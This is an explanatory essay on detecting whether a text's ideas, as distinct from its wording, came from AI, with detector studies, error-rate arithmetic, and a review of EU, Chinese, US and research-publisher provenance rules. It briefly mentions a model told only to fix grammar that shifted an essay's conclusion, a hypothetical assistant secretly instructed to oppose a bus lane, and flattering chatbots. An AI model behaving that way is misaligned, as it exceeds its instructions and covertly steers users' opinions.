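Nobody has a large collection of documents labelled by who had the ideas, so Rajendhran and colleagues used labels for who wrote the words. They took about a million English web documents of at least 500 words, from personal blogs to academic writing, that Pangram had labelled as entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. They assumed that the words and ideas in most of these documents came from the same source.

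A detector trained on the documents themselves would mostly learn to recognise AI wording. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model reduce each document to an outline, an ordered list of points. Each point has a label for its role, such as evidence or rebuttal, and a short description of its content. A language model then paraphrased the outline without seeing the document. For example, one of the 17 points in the outline of Stanley Druckenmiller's column begins "Suppressing yields masks fiscal urgency", and its paraphrase begins "Artificially depressing rates conceals the severity of budgetary crises".

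The researchers trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline alone. Little of the original wording remained, since less than 1% of the five-word sequences in these outlines also appeared in the source documents. The researchers then set the threshold so that IdeaLens would flag 1% of a separate set of 80,000 human documents. For new documents, IdeaLens uses the outline without paraphrasing it.

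To check what the outlines contributed, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a second model, ProseLens, on the full text instead. Both models started from the same language model and used the same documents and labels, so any difference between their results must come from replacing the text with an outline.

Both detectors did well when a document's words and ideas came from the same source. IdeaLens flagged 91.1% of AI documents and 0.6% of human ones, and ProseLens flagged 98.9% and 0.7%. When AI had polished, rewritten or written up a person's ideas, IdeaLens flagged 5.3% of the documents on average, and ProseLens flagged 49.3%. For student essays in which AI had made only minor corrections, the figures were 0.5% and 45.8%. The two detectors had the same labels, so the outline must be the reason IdeaLens mostly ignores wording.

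### AI writing from human plans

In one of the two main tests, Rajendhran and colleagues had AI write six new versions of each of 237 human-written documents. Each prompt revealed more of the original plan than the last, so AI wrote all the text while people supplied more and more of the ideas.

| What the AI received from the human document | IdeaLens flag rate | Pangram 4 flag rate |
|---|---|---|
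| Type of document and subject | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the central theme | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of roles, such as evidence and rebuttal | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Theme and full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

A longer prompt doesn't explain the fall in IdeaLens's flag rate, because IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level of detail when the plans came from AI documents instead.

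IdeaLens's flag rate fell most when the AI received the content of each point. Documents the AI wrote from the theme alone already covered 83% of the points in the human original, by a loose measure of similarity, yet IdeaLens flagged 86% of these documents. With the full outline, coverage rose to 98% and the flag rate fell to 24%. IdeaLens's flags therefore seem to depend more on the details within each point than on which points a document covers.

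The order of the points hardly matters either. IdeaLens still separated AI documents from human ones almost perfectly after the researchers shuffled the points, but it did little better than chance when they removed the content and left only each point's role.

IdeaLens is weak at measuring framing. The chatbot's plan may have led the resident to open with parking and leave out noise, but IdeaLens largely ignores the order of points and can't show which ones the resident would have chosen without the plan.

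### People writing from AI outlines

The other main test, which is closer to the resident's letter, used the 50 stories that 17 volunteers wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories. The volunteers never saw the AI's versions, and they worked in person, which made it harder to use AI secretly.

IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 79%). Pangram 4 flagged four, and ProseLens flagged none. These results are the best direct evidence that AI ideas can remain detectable after a person has replaced all the wording.

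This result depends on using outlines. Given the full stories instead, IdeaLens flagged only three of the 50. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that the full text exposes more of the details the writers added, which IdeaLens treats as signs of human ideas. Additions also seem to explain many of the 16 stories it missed when given outlines. Those stories generally followed the AI's plan but added events or details about their imagined worlds, and 12 had speculative or fantasy elements.

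Some other models can detect AI ideas from the full text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the same stories to general-purpose language models and asked them to judge the prose and the ideas separately. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Fable 5.2 also correctly attributed the ideas to people in all 229 fully human documents in the sample. A specialised detector may therefore soon be unnecessary, though the results depend on the model.

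Names may have made the stories easier to identify. The writers took most names from the outlines, and AI-written outlines often include a character called Mara or a town called Bellweather. When Rajendhran and colleagues substituted random names, IdeaLens's average score fell from 79.8% to 69.4%. Repeating Desai and colleagues' test with random names would show how much Fable 5.2 relied on the original ones. A letter about a real bus lane would not contain such invented names.

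The experiment also didn't have the same 17 people write stories from their own ideas or from outlines of human stories for comparison. IdeaLens flagged only about 0.1% of the human stories in another dataset, so it doesn't usually misclassify human fiction as AI. But following any outline point by point might make a story more generic. If IdeaLens also flagged many stories based on human outlines, part of the 68% would be due to following an outline rather than to the AI.

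### What makes an idea look like AI

To find out what IdeaLens had learned, Rajendhran and colleagues used language models to compare the points it scored as most human with those it scored as most AI-like. This produced 79 features, 64 of which were associated with IdeaLens's scores in the expected direction in new documents. The researchers group the main differences into four kinds, illustrated here with invented points about the bus lane.

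| Difference | Scored as more typical of AI | Scored as more typical of people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of details | The lane will affect many local businesses. | The pharmacy has no back door, so its deliveries have to cross the lane. |
| Usable specifics | The council should use stakeholder engagement and risk reduction. | The council should count vans outside the pharmacy on two weekday mornings. |
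| Strength of claims | The scheme will permanently transform the town. | The scheme may save time in the morning, but nobody has measured the evening traffic. |
| Costs | The lane will help passengers, shops and the environment. | The lane will speed up buses, but the clinic will lose its nearest stop. |

Each feature only tends to indicate AI ideas. The strongest AI-like feature listed was a promise of several benefits at once. A point with this feature still received a more human-like score than a point without it about 27% of the time, compared with 50% if the feature made no difference. People often wrote vague and overconfident prose before chatbots existed, and a chatbot with information about the street can suggest the detail about the pharmacy.

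*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in scientific peer review, using a different method. The researchers collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers, nearly all written before 2022. They had three language models polish the human reviews, expand a few human criticisms into full reviews, or review the papers from scratch. GPT-4o then labelled the idea in each sentence of the polished and expanded reviews as human, hybrid or AI, depending on whether the human source supported it fully, partly or not at all.

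GPT-4o also classified where the points came from.

| Source of the point | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Generic to the field, with no need to read the paper | 18.0% | 44.5% |
| Stated in the paper | 21.9% | 38.6% |
| Inferred from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Knowledge from outside the paper | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| The reviewer's judgement from experience | 28.9% | 11.1% |

More than half of the human points drew on outside knowledge or experience, compared with about one in seven AI points. This fits what IdeaLens learned about generic details. But the models that reviewed papers from scratch received only the paper and a request for a review, so a model that could search the literature might look more human by this measure.

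### How much of the signal is style?

Zou and colleagues built a detector, InsightShield, that tries to remove clues about style from inside the model rather than from the text. They first trained a language model to predict both who contributed a point and who wrote the sentence. They then added a layer that reduced both original predictions to near chance, while a new predictor learned to identify who had contributed the point. This was meant to discard the easy clues and keep any others that revealed an idea's source.

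InsightShield achieved an F1 score of 92 to 94 on the original sentences. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many cases of each kind a detector finds with how often its labels are right. After GPT-4o rewrote the AI-written sentences as short, neutral statements, the score fell to between 66 and 68. Labelling every sentence in the GPT-4o test set as human would score about 40.

Much of the detector's performance therefore came from style, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The rewriting turned recommendations into plain statements, so it may have removed part of the ideas too. But the researchers left the human-written sentences, a quarter of the GPT-4o test set, unchanged, so InsightShield could still have recognised some of them by their style.

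The detector also relied partly on neighbouring sentences to label each one. When Zou and colleagues replaced a sentence's neighbours with sentences from an unrelated review that had the same label, the F1 score barely changed, from 92 to 93. When the replacements had a different label, it fell to 32. The detector would therefore be unreliable if a person had taken a single argument from a chatbot, because the points around it would be the person's own.

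InsightShield has the advantage over IdeaLens of judging individual sentences and allowing for hybrid ideas. But the InsightShield study includes no AI ideas that people wrote up themselves, so only the 50 stories test a case like the resident's letter.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 essays

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays that students wrote in their own words. Its detector correctly flags 68% of the essays based on AI ideas and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

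| | 100 essays rest on AI ideas | 20 essays rest on AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| AI-based essays found | 68 | About 14 |
| AI-based essays missed | 32 | About 6 |
| Other essays wrongly flagged | 9 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 88% | 58% |

As in Schnell's example, the same detector's flags are less reliable when AI use is rarer.

The true error rates could also be quite different. IdeaLens flagged 0.01% of web pages from 2019, but 4.8% of the human text in one collection of news, fiction, academic and other writing. At 4.8%, the school would wrongly flag about 43 students in the first case and 47 in the second. If all the students had worked out their own ideas but used AI to polish their sentences, the average rate of 5.3% for AI-written versions of human ideas would be a better guide than 1%.

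Some verdicts also depend on chance, because the language model that writes the outlines can produce a different one each time it reads the same document. Rajendhran and colleagues extracted five outlines from each of 400 documents. IdeaLens gave the same verdict all five times for 94% of documents drawn at random, but for only 52.5% of documents close to the threshold. A school should therefore run a borderline essay through IdeaLens several times, though a stable verdict could still be wrong.

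The same scores are more useful for estimating how common AI ideas are in a group. The estimated share is

(flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first case, the school flags 77 essays, so the estimate is (0.077 − 0.01) ÷ (0.68 − 0.01) = 10%, which is correct. If the detection rate could be anywhere from 54% to 79%, the estimate ranges from about 9% to 13%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate affects the estimate more. If that rate were 4.8% instead of 1%, the same 77 flags would imply that fewer than 5% of the essays rest on AI ideas.

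A school would need to measure both rates on essays like its own, because the 68% comes from short stories whose writers closely followed an AI outline.

### Resemblance is not influence

IdeaLens measures how closely a document's ideas resemble those in AI-written documents. It can't measure AI's influence on the writer, because a single document doesn't show what its writer would have written without AI.

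Suppose a resident who has never used a chatbot writes that the bus lane will harm businesses, inconvenience families and damage the community. IdeaLens might well flag this letter, because the points could apply to almost any road scheme. Another resident follows a chatbot's plan but adds details about the pharmacy's deliveries and an elderly mother's walk to the clinic. IdeaLens might miss that letter, although AI influenced only the second resident. Bhat and colleagues found that writers often adapt an assistant's suggestions to their own experience, so influence may be hardest to detect when people have done this.

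The stories in the experiment also contained unusually many AI ideas. Writers had instructions to follow the outline as closely as possible, omit nothing and add only minimal details, and their stories kept 94% of the outline on average. Someone who brainstorms with a chatbot may take one suggestion out of ten, combine it with something a neighbour said, and forget where the suggestion came from. No published test shows how often IdeaLens would flag the resulting text.

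A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive no AI help, an AI-suggested theme, three AI-suggested points or a full AI outline, and then have them write unaided. If the flag rate rose steadily with the amount of help, IdeaLens would be useful for measuring lighter influence. The flag rate in the group without help would be the false positive rate for the same kind of writer and task.

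A chatbot may change a writer's opinion without leaving any AI-like ideas in the text. The resident might turn against the lane after talking to a chatbot, then write only about the walk to the clinic. That point is specific, true and entirely from the resident's own life. The chatbot influenced which side the resident took, and IdeaLens wasn't designed to detect that.

### Mixed ideas and Druckenmiller's column

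Many documents have no single source of ideas. When GPT-4o expanded people's criticisms into full reviews for Zou and colleagues, 69% of the sentences were hybrid. IdeaLens has only two labels, human and AI, and Rajendhran and colleagues say neither fits such documents. They found that reviews AI wrote from a person's notes scored 68.5% on average, compared with 77.1% for reviews it wrote from the paper alone and 4.1% for human reviews it had polished. The reviews written from notes therefore looked much more like AI reviews than like polished human ones, but the score doesn't measure what share of their ideas came from AI.

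IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's column a score of 98.3%, well above the threshold of 86.3%, and so flagged the column's ideas as AI-generated. This score is not the probability that AI came up with the argument, because that probability also depends on how often columnists get their arguments from AI, which nobody knows.

In the test with human plans, IdeaLens flagged 86% of documents when a person supplied the theme and AI worked out the rest, but only 7% when AI followed a person's full outline. The score for Druckenmiller's column is therefore consistent with his supplying the thesis and AI the supporting points, or with AI supplying nearly everything. It is evidence that he didn't plan every point, but it can't rule out that he did, because some people's own arguments resemble AI's.

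Researchers could check this result by scoring Druckenmiller's earlier writing and speeches. The column refers to his past warnings about fiscal policy, and if IdeaLens also flagged warnings from before 2022, its score for the column would be much weaker evidence of AI use. Chat logs or early notes would be better evidence than this check. Rajendhran and colleagues describe the score as a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the column, and warn that such scores "must not be used by themselves as conclusive evidence" of AI use.

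### A reference point that moves

IdeaLens compares new documents with examples of human ideas, but these may already contain AI ideas because its training documents come from web pages collected between 2024 and 2026. If the resident's letter had been among them, Pangram would have labelled it human because of its wording, and IdeaLens would have learned to treat the chatbot's plan as human thinking. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how common such documents are.

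IdeaLens will flag more documents that people wrote themselves if people absorb more ideas from AI. Suppose it now flags 1% of these documents, and this later rises to 5% because the arguments AI often makes have become common. Some of the flagged writers will have picked up those arguments from colleagues or newspapers without ever using a chatbot. If the developers raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, the tool will flag fewer of these writers, but the rate will no longer show that the arguments have spread.

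AI ideas also change as new models are released. IdeaLens detected 97% of stories by an older set of models, but only 51% to 79% of those by four models released after its training documents were collected. Pangram 4 still detected at least 99% of the newer models' stories. Retraining IdeaLens on text from newer models may help, unless those models' ideas are harder to detect because they have become more like people's.

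Researchers could avoid the moving reference point by keeping one version of IdeaLens and its threshold fixed. When tested on web pages from April 2019, which can't contain ideas from ChatGPT, it flagged about one in 10,000. Researchers could run the same version on comparable human-worded writing from each later year and look for a rise after ChatGPT's release, using the same checks as for AI-favoured words. Such a rise would be evidence that AI ideas were spreading through text that people wrote themselves.

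## Judging whether provenance rules reach the influence

If AI ideas are spreading through text that people write themselves, rules about the origin of text may do little to reveal or limit this. A provenance rule is a law or policy that requires someone to mark, detect or disclose where content came from. Four questions help to judge one:

1. What harm is it meant to prevent?
2. What event triggers it?
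3. What evidence does anyone need to apply it?
4. Which kinds of AI use does it leave untouched?

Suppose a local newspaper decides to label every letter that contains AI-written sentences, so that readers don't mistake a machine's words for a neighbour's. The evidence could be a detector's result, a watermark or the writer's admission. The rule doesn't apply to a resident who followed a chatbot's plan but wrote every sentence alone. That is a failing only if the newspaper also wanted to know whose thinking it was printing. The rule is adequate if the newspaper was worried about fake letters from people who don't exist.

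### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The most far-reaching provenance rule in force is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT notes that amendments in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Three of its duties matter here:

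- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide systems for generating content must mark the output in a way that software can read, and make it detectable.
- Organisations and professionals that use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must label it visibly.

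The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the obligations are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale. They also list freedom of thought among the rights that transparency helps uphold, so protecting independent thinking is partly within the aim. But the duties to mark and label apply only when AI has generated or altered content.

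Minor edits are exempt from marking. The non-binding guidelines count grammar correction, light stylistic polishing and translation as minor, but not rewriting that changes a text's meaning, style or structure. This line can be hard to apply. When Abdulhai and colleagues told a model to fix only the grammar of a student's essay, the model made the conclusion more favourable to self-driving cars. The same instruction could therefore produce an exempt edit in one essay and a substantial alteration in another.

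The visible label has a wider exception. A publisher doesn't need one if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. The review must include fact-checking, and a spellcheck is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. An EU newspaper could therefore print a column like Stanley Druckenmiller's without a label, even if AI had written all of it, if the paper's editors had properly checked the argument and the facts.

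Purely personal use is also exempt from labelling, and the guidelines give the example of students who have AI write their homework. A resident who asked a chatbot to write the whole bus-lane letter would probably not have to label it. Neither would a newspaper that only printed the letter, because it had no say in how the resident used AI. The chatbot's provider would still have to mark the text.

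The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does cover conversations, whatever anyone writes afterwards. The European Commission says this should help people judge how far to trust a system and avoid relying on it too much. But a resident who opens a chatbot usually knows what it is, and the notice doesn't show which arguments the chatbot has left out. The guidelines exempt text autocompletion from this duty, although opinionated autocompletion changed people's views in the co-writing experiments. Longer suggestions may still need a machine-readable mark, but the mark doesn't help when someone reads a suggestion and then types their own sentence.

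### China's labels and US copyright

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in effect since 1 September 2025, require many AI services to add visible labels to what they generate, and all the services they cover to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers. If there is no hidden label but the user says AI generated the content, the platform must warn that it may be AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it must warn that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

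The measures require people who post AI-generated content to declare it, with no exception for personal use or for text that an editor has reviewed. In this respect they cover more AI-written text than the EU's visible label does. But they leave a gap, because a service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

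Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* describes the targets as deepfakes, false information, fraud and academic dishonesty. The measures define the content they cover as information generated or synthesised with AI, so a letter that a resident wrote from a chatbot's plan would not count.

The US Copyright Office addresses a different question, whether anyone can own the result. In January 2025 it concluded that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Prompts alone don't give a person enough control, however detailed they are. According to the Office's report, brainstorming with AI, such as asking for song ideas or a preliminary outline, should not affect protection if the user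 is "referencing, but not incorporating, the output" (quoted in Privacy World, 2025).

The resident would therefore own the copyright in the bus-lane letter. This makes sense for copyright, which protects the way people express ideas and leaves the ideas free for anyone to use. But citing the Copyright Office doesn't show that the letter's argument is the resident's own, because copyright law is designed not to address whose ideas they are.

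### Policies that cover ideas

Some research institutions have gone further. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* covers the 2027 meeting of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. It requires authors to disclose AI help with proposing or refining hypotheses, developing conceptual frameworks, designing experiments and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper or editing it, so on these points it is stricter about AI's help with ideas than with wording.

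The categories are least clear for the beginning of a project. Brainstorming, finding research topics and identifying gaps are in the "recommended" category, while proposing a hypothesis is in the "required" one. A scientist who asks a chatbot what nobody has studied yet, and gets back a question with a likely answer, could put the conversation in either category.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and many other journals, sorts uses of AI by risk in its framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026). A middle category covers AI that may influence "interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement". Authors may use AI this way if they check the results and disclose what they did. They may not present AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as a person's own work.

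Asking AI to suggest a structure can influence judgement, although the low-risk category includes it on the assumption that it only helps with organisation. For example, the plan for the bus-lane letter framed the issue by putting parking first and leaving out noise.

Two other policies cover AI's influence on ideas. Since March 2026, Brazil's national research council has required the scientists it supports to declare any use of generative AI at any phase of their research, according to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026). The *LLM Policy* of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) bars peer reviewers from asking a language model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points or for an outline of the review. This rule applies even if the reviewer then writes every word alone.

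The table shows what each of the main rules means for a person's finished text.

| Use of AI | EU Article 50 | China's measures | US copyright | ICLR authors | Springer Nature authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brainstorming, then writing alone** | No duty | No duty | No effect on rights | Disclosure recommended, and required for hypotheses | Disclose if AI adds intellectual content |
| **Conversation that changes the writer's view** | No duty | No duty | No effect on rights | Disclosure required if AI helped interpret results | Disclose if AI may influence judgement |
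| **Co-writing** | Provider marks longer AI passages | Declare AI passages when posting | Rights in the human parts | Disclosure recommended | Disclose |
| **Polishing** | Minor edits exempt | Unclear for small edits | No effect on rights | Disclosure recommended | Permitted, should be declared |
| **Full generation** | Provider marks text; some publishers must label it | Declare when posting | No rights from prompts alone | Disclosure recommended for the text, required for many ideas | Barred if AI replaces the author's judgement |

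The two governments' labelling rules cover only words. The research policies also cover ideas, but they depend almost entirely on what authors choose to report.

### The case for rules about text

Provenance rules deal with serious harms that have little to do with independent thinking. If someone publishes a fake statement from the mayor cancelling the bus lane, the harm comes from people believing the mayor made it. A scientist who has AI invent survey results deceives readers about evidence, even if the scientist's own ideas are original. In both cases the content's origin matters, so a reliable mark or an honest disclosure would help.

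The editorial exception in Article 50 also has a sound purpose. A reader who finds an error in a reviewed article can complain to a named publisher, which is responsible for the article no matter who or what wrote it. But a website may publish automatically generated articles on EU policy that nobody has checked, and the label warns readers of that possibility.

Rules about words are also easier to enforce. A regulator can test whether a company adds a watermark, but would have to question the resident or read private messages to find out where the resident got the idea about parking.

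Watermarks can even protect public debate. Suppose a parking company generates 500 letters against the bus lane and sends them to the council under different names. If the letters kept their watermarks, the council could discover that 500 apparent opinions came from one source. The visible label wouldn't help, because the guidelines don't treat private correspondence as published.

### What the rules leave out

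Provenance rules are strong against fake statements, but they don't solve the problem of the resident's letter. Anyone can satisfy most of them by rewriting an AI text by hand, which removes the wording but may leave the argument intact. If it does, the rewritten letter would influence the council in the same way as the original, though only the original would carry a mark.

Enforcing provenance rules with detectors can also encourage writers to use more AI. Schnell recounts that when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of non-native speakers' essays in 2023, the average flag rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. Newer detectors are much better, but writers who fear a false accusation could still use more AI to avoid one.

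Labels might also mislead people about unlabeled text. Suppose a website has 100 letters about the bus lane. AI wrote 20 of them, and all 20 are labeled. Of the other 80, residents wrote 30 from a chatbot's plan and 50 without any AI. A reader who takes a missing label to mean that the argument is the writer's own will be wrong about 30 of the 80 letters, or 37.5%. Without labels, the same reader might have been more cautious about all 100 letters.

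Researchers could test how many readers would make this mistake by showing people the same 80 letters, either alone or among 20 labelled ones, and asking how many of the 80 writers had got their arguments from AI. If people who saw labels gave a lower number, the labels would be creating false confidence. A website could then try a more exact label, such as "AI wrote some of this text", with a note that other letters may draw on AI research.

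### Is this the main way AI shapes thought?

The claim that provenance rules miss the *main* influence of AI is much stronger than the claim that they miss an important one. It requires a comparison between two totals: how much AI changes people's thinking through text it wrote, and how much it changes their thinking when none of its text remains. A rough measure of each is

people exposed × average change per person × duration × (1 + onward spread)

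Onward spread is the extra change that occurs when affected people influence others, as a fraction of the original change. For example, if 100 people change their opinion by one point each, and what they say then moves other people by 20 points in total, onward spread is 0.2.

In an invented town, 50,000 people read an AI-written column against the bus lane. The column shifts their opinions by 0.02 points on average for one month, with an onward spread of 0.1. Another 2,000 people discuss the lane with a chatbot and then write or speak in their own words. Their opinions shift by 0.30 points for two months, with an onward spread of 0.25.

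- **AI-written column:** 50,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 1.1 = 1,100
- **Conversations:** 2,000 × 0.30 × 2 × 1.25 = 1,500

The conversations have more influence. But if the column moved its readers by 0.03 points instead of 0.02, its total would be 1,650 and it would have more influence than the conversations. To detect that 0.01-point difference, an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group if opinions have a standard deviation of one point.

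The real quantities are far less certain than the invented ones.

| Quantity | Through text AI wrote | With no AI text remaining |
|---|---|---|
| **People exposed** | Researchers have counted AI text in some publications, but not its readers | Many people use chatbots, but the share who take opinions or ideas from them is unknown |
| **Change per exposure** | Known for some messages written to persuade | Known for some conversations, mostly with models told to persuade |
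| **Duration** | Largely unknown | Weeks for part of the effect of conversation; unknown for co-writing |
| **Onward spread** | Unknown | Unknown for opinions, though AI-favoured words have spread into speech |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions about 1.5 times as far as a short message from the same model. If both effects lasted equally long and spread equally far, the message would have the same total effect as the conversation if it reached about 1.5 times as many people. A newspaper column can easily have thousands of readers for each person who discusses its subject with a chatbot. But few people read a column as attentively as a paid participant reads a message, and most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade.

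If Druckenmiller would have published much the same argument without AI, most of the column's effect on readers is not AI's influence. If the chatbot supplied the argument, the column carried AI ideas to readers and would have had a similar effect had he typed every word himself. The two totals can overlap because a chatbot can change a writer's mind and also supply the sentences that change readers' minds.

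This evidence doesn't show which total is larger, so "main" is unproven, but the policy question doesn't depend on the answer. A rule's effect depends on how much influence it prevents or reveals, and a label on AI text prevents none if readers are persuaded anyway. Warnings about biased assistants and flattering chatbots have had disappointing results, which is a reason to test labels before relying on them to protect people's judgement.

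### Alternatives and their costs

#### Disclosing AI's role in ideas

The easiest alternative is to ask people what AI contributed to their thinking. Xexéo proposes that authors describe AI's role in each section or paragraph, including help with ideas that left no copied sentences. They would also record how they reviewed the AI's contribution, how much control they kept, and whether prompts or drafts survive.

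So far, authors rarely disclose even simpler uses of AI. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, cites an analysis by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed its use. The rate had risen to only 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025.

Authors who disclose AI use may also lose readers' trust. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a scientist less for delegating part of a project to a language model than to a doctoral student, and expected less accurate results. The participants were not scientists, and nobody told them how the scientist had checked the work. But if readers react the same way, authors have a reason not to disclose AI-generated ideas, which are much harder to detect than AI-written sentences.

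Even a complete and honest disclosure can't establish what the resident would have thought without the chatbot. It is easier to test, as Mirończuk suggests, whether authors understand their claims and can justify and defend them without appealing to the AI's output.

Interviewing students is a good way to look for AI's influence on their thinking because, as Schnell points out, an author can answer follow-up questions about a finished essay. Fifteen-minute interviews about 1,000 essays would take 250 hours, so a school might have to interview a random sample. The interviews would show whether students understood their arguments, but a student can fully understand an argument that came from a chatbot.

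#### Keeping a record of the process

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires stronger evidence. Peer reviewers who use a language model to generate or edit any part of a review must submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. If the final review differs substantially from that assessment, the conference may treat this as misrepresentation.

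This gives the conference a record of what the reviewer thought before using AI, which a finished text doesn't provide. The record is an imperfect baseline, because people also change their minds when they reread a paper, and reviewers could ask a chatbot for the "original" assessment. The conference forbids this and may use detectors to look for it, but a detector would miss a reviewer who reworded the chatbot's criticisms.

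The requirement to submit the conversation has another gap because, read literally, it applies only when a reviewer uses AI to generate or edit the review. A reviewer who discusses the paper with a chatbot and then writes the review alone must disclose the AI use, but would not have to submit the conversation.

#### Testing what models do to users

Regulators or companies could measure influence directly by running experiments like those of Hewitt and colleagues on each important model. This is the only alternative here that can show a change in opinion without examining anyone's private writing. It would also reveal influence that individual users can't notice, such as a small average shift in one direction.

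Good tests need many participants. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a regulator would need about 800 people per group, assuming that adjusting for earlier answers removes half the unexplained variation. Testing six models and a control group on each of 12 topics would take about 67,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than that for their persuasion experiments, so such a study is feasible, but someone would have to repeat it as companies replaced their models.

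A cheaper first step is to examine the models' advice, as Pradhan and colleagues did. Researchers could then recruit people only for the topics on which a model seemed one-sided. They would still need to decide which changes in opinion count as harm, since accurate information changes opinions too.

#### Banning manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some influence whether or not any text survives. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

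A writing assistant with a hidden instruction to oppose bus lanes might count as deceptive. But a regulator would also have to show impaired decisions and significant harm, and a half-point change of opinion about a bus lane is unlikely to be enough. An ordinary chatbot that happens to mention parking first is even less likely to fall under the ban. The high threshold protects normal persuasion, but it also leaves most of the influence in these experiments outside the ban.

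A newer Chinese rule, in force since 15 July 2026, covers services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. According to Economic Information Daily's summary, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers may not cater to users excessively, encourage emotional dependency, or use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions. These rules govern the conversation itself, so they apply even if the user never writes anything.

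#### Changing the tool or the order of work

Companies could also design writing assistants to make influence less likely. An assistant could wait until the writer asks for help instead of offering a sentence at every pause, and could show arguments on several sides. It could also ask questions, like the assistant that Maier and colleagues tested, though companies may be reluctant to make such a demanding tool the default.

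Even without better tools, schools and employers can ask people to write down their own view before opening a chatbot. In *Timing Matters*, the ideas of people who thought alone first were much less similar to the model's than the ideas of people who used it from the start. The study doesn't show whether their opinions were more independent a month later, and a few minutes of unaided thinking can't prevent all of a chatbot's later influence.

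The main drawback of an unaided first stage is the time it takes, but it may also be much harder for someone who relies on AI because of a disability or who is working in a second language. A teacher could allow dictation or translation during that stage but not suggestions about content. Without supervision, the teacher would have to trust students to follow these rules.

### Privacy and free inquiry

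A serious objection to any attempt to police influence on thought is that people have always taken ideas from books, friends and teachers without accounting for them, and they need to be able to explore bad arguments in private before deciding what they believe. If the council demanded residents' chat histories along with their letters, some residents would avoid asking AI about unpopular positions, and others might stop writing to the council.

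A government with the power to prohibit harmful influence could also use that power to restrict dissent. In China's rules for human-like AI, the list that prohibits emotional manipulation also prohibits content that endangers the nation's honour or promotes separatism, according to Economic Information Daily.

This objection is strongest against compulsory records for ordinary writers. The resident has as much right to be persuaded by a chatbot as by a neighbour, and the council has no good reason to investigate which of them suggested the point about parking. Article 50 is better in this respect, because the European Commission advises providers not to process information about who created a text when they mark and detect AI content.

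The objection has much less force against experiments with volunteers, because researchers can measure a model's average effect without reading anyone else's conversations. It is also weaker when people have agreed to provide independent judgement. A conference chooses several reviewers to compare separate opinions, and if they all begin with the same chatbot's list of weaknesses, it may receive one opinion several times. The conference can reasonably require reviewers to provide a first assessment of their own, provided that only the people running the review process can see it, but it would be unreasonable to require this of everyone who writes to a newspaper.
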